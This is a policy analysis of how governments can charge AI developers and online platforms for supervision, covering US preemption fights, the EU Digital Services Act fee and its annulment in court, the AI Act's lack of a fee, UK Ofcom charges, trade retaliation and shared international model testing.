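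An executive order from December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

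A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so none of this removes New York's assessment. But pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. A state that expects to collect a few million dollars in fees may decide that they aren't worth risking a larger federal grant.

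Congress could override state laws directly, but it has struggled to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a reconciliation bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year override.

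The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws is mostly about rules rather than fees. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argues for one consistent national approach. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's bill, objects that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise more tax revenue. CCIA based that estimate on its own assumptions, and a $20 million supervision fee could account for very little of it.

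The FRONTIER Act is the most important bill for state charges. The July version from the US House of Representatives would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The section containing this restriction doesn't mention taxes or fees, so courts would have to decide whether a duty to pay counts as such an obligation.

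New York could argue that its assessment only pays for administration. Developers could reply that they must file a statement and pay before they can operate, and that the bill's section on auditing covers some requirements to register. They could also argue that the payment is part of a law about transparency and incident reporting. New York might answer that its law isn't "new", but the bill doesn't make clear whether "new" refers to laws passed later or to any duty that federal law doesn't already impose.

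Even if New York won that argument, it would have few costs left to recover once Congress had blocked most of the RAISE Act's duties.

A state evaluation fee would be at greater risk of preemption, because the July text expressly covers outside audits and evaluations. A research levy might survive more easily than either fee, because it would require developers to pay but not to disclose, test or report anything. It might not need the bill's exception for generally applicable laws, which wouldn't protect a levy aimed at AI developers.

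Representative Trahan's revision would leave more protective state laws in place, according to the summary she released on November 19. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the full text wasn't yet public.

Under the revised approach, New York's assessment would probably survive along with any stronger duties it pays for. But a fee doesn't protect anyone by itself, so someone would still have to decide whether it counts as part of a more protective law. Congress could settle this with one sentence letting states charge developers the reasonable cost of administering any law the federal act leaves in force.

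## Checking legal authority in Europe and across borders

The European Union already makes the largest online companies pay for their own supervision. EU legislation clearly authorizes the fee, but in September 2025 a court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission, the EU's executive, had put part of the formula in the wrong legal document.

### How the Digital Services Act fee works

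The Digital Services Act regulates how online platforms and search engines handle matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to children. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission supervises these services directly, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists paying an annual supervisory fee among the services' duties.

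These services now include an AI chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. It was the first standalone AI service to come under the Commission's direct supervision, as Brandstätter and Tar reported in *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (2026).

Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and charges the companies that amount. The detailed rules, which the EU publishes on its legal database EUR-Lex, divide the total according to each service's users in the EU:

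fee before the cap = estimated cost × (service's user score × share of the year it was designated) ÷ (sum of the same product for all services)

A service with 45 to 55 million monthly users scores 1, and every additional 10 million users adds 0.2. A company with several designated services pays for each one.

Article 43 of the act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, then caps each company's total fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the cap is based on the whole group's net income. The Commission divides the amount left unpaid because of the cap among the other companies, again by number of users, until it has charged the full amount or every company has reached its cap.

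The table applies these rules to three imaginary companies that have to cover €50 million. Each has one service, designated all year.

| Company | Monthly EU users | Worldwide profit | Share by users | Cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €100 billion | €20 million | €50 million | €48 million |
| B | 200 million | €4 billion | €20 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| C | 100 million | Loss | €10 million | €0 | €0 |

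Company A pays for most of the supervision of B and all of the supervision of C. If A's profit fell to €60 billion, its cap would fall to €30 million, and nobody would owe the remaining €18 million. An AI supervisor with only five fee-paying companies, some of them unprofitable, could easily have such a gap.

The actual fee produced similar results in its first year. Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported that, according to preliminary figures, X and Amazon owed nothing because they had made losses in 2022. Amazon's revenue that year was $514 billion. Alphabet and Meta were due to pay about €31 million of the €45.2 million total.

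OpenAI could benefit in the same way. ChatGPT must comply with the stricter rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), so its first substantial bill should come late that year. If OpenAI makes a loss in 2026, it will owe nothing, and profitable companies such as Google and Meta will pay for supervising ChatGPT. Any cap on a fee for AI developers should therefore be based on revenue, not profit.

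The Commission has also found it hard to predict its costs. In 2024 it charged companies €58.2 million for the following year's work, Euronews (2025) reported. It spent only €42.6 million of that, partly because it hired staff later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Another €3.6 million came from the EU's general budget, for work such as general policy guidance and help with supervising smaller services.

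The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) shows that the unspent €15.7 million reduces the total companies must pay in 2026 from €58.5 million to €42.9 million. Whereas New York's utility regulator corrects each company's own bill, the Commission only lowers the next total, so a company that paid in 2024 and has since lost its designation gets nothing back.

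### Why the court annulled the fee decisions

The Commission needed comparable user numbers to divide the first bill, but the companies had counted their users in different ways, and some wanted their figures kept confidential. So the Commission took data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It described that method in an annex to each company's fee decision.

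In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court allowed the Commission to use outside data, rejecting TikTok's argument that it should have used the companies' own numbers. The court considered a common method a sensible way to treat companies equally.

The Digital Services Act requires the detailed method for calculating the fee to be set in a delegated act, a general rule that supplements the legislation. The Commission has to consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object to it. A decision that sets one company's fee is an implementing act and doesn't get the same scrutiny.

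The Commission had adopted a delegated act in 2023, but its only provision on user numbers was a list of three possible sources of information. The judges held that the method for counting users is an essential part of the fee calculation, because user numbers determine each company's share, so the Commission couldn't leave it to an annex. The Commission objected that a detailed method would need frequent updates, but the judges replied that the legislation lets the Commission adopt delegated acts partly because markets and technology change.

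Meta and TikTok did not get their money back. The General Court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and was concerned that refunds would leave the Commission without the means to supervise. It kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission replaces them, which it must do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. The Commission called this a "formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

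The Commission appealed against the Meta judgment on November 20, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*). It also appealed against the TikTok judgment. The 12 months don't start while the appeals are pending. If the Commission loses, it will have to adopt a proper method and then issue new decisions for 2023.

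A replacement method has been slow to appear. In May 2025, before the judgments, the Commission said it would propose a change to the fee rule by the end of June, according to Newman's *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (2025). The Commission's June 2026 cost estimate still relied on the 2023 rules and didn't mention a new method. That August, Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) described the problem as unresolved, including for smaller services that don't know whether they have crossed the 45-million-user threshold.

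By the end of March 2026, the number of pending court cases over the fees for 2023, 2024 and 2025 had grown to eleven, with Google, Amazon and Zalando among the companies suing. Some object to basing the cap on the whole group's profit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). If they win, a profitable group might be able to cut its fee by running its platform through a subsidiary that makes a loss. Still, every company paid its 2025 fee on time, so the lawsuits haven't interrupted the Commission's income.

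### Putting the formula in the right instrument

A drafter can avoid most of this by separating the formula from the numbers that go into it. Any choice that affects how every bill is divided belongs in the statute or in the type of rule the statute names. For an AI fee based on revenue, this includes how to define revenue, how to treat affiliates, where the figures come from and how to estimate them when a developer doesn't supply accounts. The yearly decision should only apply those rules to one developer's figures.

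The law should also define each measure once. Garot argues in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the judgments should oblige the Commission to count users the same way for the fee, for designation and for the numbers that platforms publish. Likewise, an AI law that uses revenue both to identify large developers and to divide the bill should have one definition of revenue, or state openly that it has two.

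Using the right legal instrument can take much less time than two rounds of litigation. The EU amended a delegated act to change the fees its securities regulator charges administrators of financial benchmarks. The Commission adopted the amendment on October 29, 2025, and the EU's official journal published it about 15 weeks later, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on fees payable to ESMA under Benchmark Regulation* (2026).

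### Charging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's fee. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. But the act doesn't let it bill the developer for the test or for a share of the AI Office's costs. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but fines can't replace a fee, because the Commission has to pay evaluators before it can find a violation.

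The act does mention fees elsewhere. National authorities can ask the Commission's panel of scientific experts for help, and the act allows the experts to charge member states for it. The private bodies that certify some high-risk systems charge the systems' makers, with lower fees for small firms. Both provisions suggest that the legislators would have explicitly included a fee for model developers if they had wanted one.

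In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They included a fee, paid by the applicant, for AI Office assessments of high-risk systems that need outside certification before sale. This fee would cover the evaluation of a finished system but not the supervision of general-purpose models. The 2026 negotiations were mainly about delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on this fee should check the final wording.

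ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act lets the Commission spend fees from that law on checking how ChatGPT handles illegal content, but not on enforcing the AI Act against the model behind it. The Commission also can't create an AI Act fee through a delegated act, because the AI Act doesn't delegate any power over fees to it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies, has no supervisory fee either, and the Commission had no plans to introduce one, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

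The cleanest solution is to add an article to the AI Act, similar to Article 43 of the Digital Services Act but with a fee cap based on revenue. It should list the costs that developers must cover, including evaluations by outside experts, and reserve the fees for that work.

### Why an EU tax needs every government's consent

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act under Article 114 of its main treaty, which covers rules for the internal market. Such a law needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Legislators could add a supervision fee to the AI Act by the same procedure, because the fee would be part of a regulatory system.

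Article 114 excludes "fiscal provisions", which the EU's highest court has read broadly enough to include rules on collecting taxes. Other articles require unanimity to harmonize national taxes. The European Commission's *Estimated revenue projections for own resources based on digital services* (2026) explains that a digital tax to fund the EU budget would need unanimity twice, once for a common tax base and once for the decision to send the money to the EU. Each country would then have to approve that second decision under its own constitution.

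Governments guard this veto because large sums are at stake. The European Commission estimates that a 3 percent tax on digital advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data would raise about €5 billion a year, more than 100 times the supervisory fee for 2026. A similar proposal from 2018 failed because a few governments, including Ireland's and Sweden's, opposed it.

A levy for general safety research would probably need unanimous approval from member states too, because it looks more like a tax than a fee. The answer is less clear for a pooled fund that pays evaluators. The EU used Article 114 to make banks contribute to a fund for rescuing or winding down failing banks, but governments signed a separate treaty to transfer and share the money. An evaluation fund would be easier to defend legally if it spent each year's contributions on testing the companies that paid them than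 if it built up billions.

Governments that want a research levy sooner can impose their own. Spain, France and Italy already have national digital services taxes, which raised about €1.7 billion in 2024.

### Ofcom's fees and a British charge for AI testing

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charges online companies for enforcing the Online Safety Act 2023. Its formula is simpler than the EU's:

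fee = rate × worldwide revenue from the regulated service

Ofcom sets the rate so that the fees cover the yearly cost of its online-safety work and no more. Companies pay if this revenue is at least £250 million, unless they make less than £10 million of it in Britain. Ofcom expected the rate to be about 0.02 to 0.03 percent. For example, if its costs were £100 million and the companies' combined revenue were £400 billion, the rate would be 0.025 percent. A company with £10 billion in revenue would owe £2.5 million, even if it made a loss.

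Worldwide revenue is a crude measure of how much British supervision a company needs. Two companies with £10 billion in worldwide revenue pay the same fee even if one makes 40 percent of it in Britain and the other makes 2 percent. Ofcom can use this measure because Parliament chose it and Britain has no equivalent of the Commerce Clause, which makes it risky for American states to base fees on worldwide revenue.

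The Online Safety Act couldn't support a general charge for testing AI models. It covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share content, but its duties concern illegal material and harm to children, not whether a model could escape its developer's control. The AI Security Institute tests for that, but it has no statutory power to charge anyone.

British ministers can't give themselves the power to charge fees. The Bill of Rights 1689 forbids the government to levy money without Parliament's consent, and courts have applied the rule even to small charges. In the early 1920s they struck down a charge of two pence a gallon that the government made a dairy pay for a license to buy milk. In 1991 the House of Lords held that a London council couldn't charge property developers £25 for advice before they applied for planning permission, because no statute authorized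 the fee.

The UK government could probably sell an optional test under an ordinary contract, but a compulsory charge needs an act of Parliament specifying who pays, which costs the charge may cover and who sets the rate. The act should also give the AI Security Institute a right to test models and let it keep the fees, which would normally go to the Treasury. If the institute's £66 million budget came from developers with £300 billion in combined revenue, the rate would be about 0.02 percent, close to the rate Ofcom charges.

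A research levy would need its own clear statutory power, as the gambling levy did. If ministers wanted it to raise more than the cost of regulation, the House of Commons would have to approve it as a tax.

### Trade rules and American retaliation

Most frontier developers are American, so a charge in Europe or Britain would fall mainly on foreign companies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services allows this, but where a country has promised to open a market, it must treat foreign suppliers no less favorably than similar domestic ones. Even identical rules can violate this requirement if they put foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage.

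A threshold is safer if legislators can explain it without mentioning nationality. Suppose a European government charged only developers with more than €50 billion in revenue, and its largest domestic developer earned €2 billion. If that developer's models needed the same tests as the larger companies' models, American companies could reasonably suspect that the government had picked the threshold to protect it. A threshold based on what a model can do would be easier to defend. The Digital Services Act uses the same user threshold for everyone, and Peers notes that nearly half of the companies designated under it aren't American.

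A cost-based fee also has more support in trade law than a tax on sales. Under rules that the EU, Britain, the United States and dozens of other WTO members agreed in 2021, fees for permission to provide a service must be reasonable, transparent and based on legal authority. A fee that pays for a model's evaluation before release could meet these conditions. Supporters of a research levy would instead have to argue that it complies with the general ban on discrimination.

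Trade law may matter less than American politics. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose policies it considers unfair to American business. It has used this power against digital services taxes. In 2020 it announced 25 percent tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods in response to France's tax, but suspended them before they took effect.

Threats alone have changed policy. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

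The US government now objects to EU digital rules as well as taxes. In December 2025 the US trade representative's office responded to those rules by threatening European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, with fees or restrictions. The US government has also announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine on X under the Digital Services Act, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Calling a charge a fee rather than a tax therefore won't prevent a dispute.

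When US officials planned tariffs over digital taxes in 2021, they tried to roughly match the amount each tax took from American companies. On that basis, a €50 million supervision fee would justify far smaller tariffs than a tax that raised €5 billion. But a president who objects to the supervision itself may threaten tariffs much larger than the fee. A European government should decide in advance whether it would keep the fee if the United States threatened tariffs on its car exports, because a supervisor that loses its income halfway through the year can't pay its evaluators.

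### When several governments charge for the same work

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission alone enforces the strictest rules for large platforms, so they don't have to pay 27 national regulators for the same supervision. The EU, Britain and the United States have no such arrangement with one another. Tax treaties don't help either, since they mostly prevent double taxation of income and don't cover regulatory fees.

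Suppose 20 governments each set up a supervisor costing $20 million a year and divide the cost among the five developers in the earlier example in proportion to worldwide revenue. The developers would together pay $400 million a year, or 0.1 percent of their revenue. They could afford it, but much of the money would pay for supervisors to repeat each other's work.

Repeated testing would waste specialists' time as well as money. If 20 governments each evaluated the same model, at the earlier estimate of $350,000 or one person's work for a year, the evaluations would cost $7 million and occupy 20 specialists for a year. If one team did the full evaluation and the other 19 governments each put a tenth of the effort into checking it, the total would be about $1 million and just under three years of one person's work, and the remaining specialists could test something new.

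Regulators already share work this way. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration also rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories. Each regulator still decides for itself what companies may sell.

AI regulators could likewise accept one another's test results without accepting one another's conclusions. They would have to agree on which version of the model to test, what tools and time evaluators get, and who may see the results. Some tests for biological or cyber dangers would remain secret, so a few countries might share those only with close allies. The WTO's services agreement allows such arrangements, but members must give other countries a fair chance to join.

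Recognition reduces charges only if the law also limits each government's fee to the cost of its additional work. In this example, that cost would be $35,000 instead of $350,000.

A shared fund could also send each developer a single bill. Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organization, already does this for airlines, charging them once for a flight through several European countries and passing the money on to the governments. An AI fund could use the payment to cover the common tests and give each government its share for local supervision. Dividing the bill according to sales in each participating country would keep them from all charging for the same worldwide revenue.

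Each government would still need a law that makes its developers or sellers pay, and the EU would need one that lets it take part. The United States would probably not let a fund test unreleased American models unless the US government had a say in choosing the evaluators. Giving it that say in exchange for access would be reasonable, as long as no single government could stop a test or suppress its results.

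Governments would also disagree about how much testing is enough. A government that wanted an extra test could pay for it first, then ask the fund for a refund if the test revealed a danger that the common evaluation had missed. Without the possibility of a refund, each government would have a reason to wait for another to pay.
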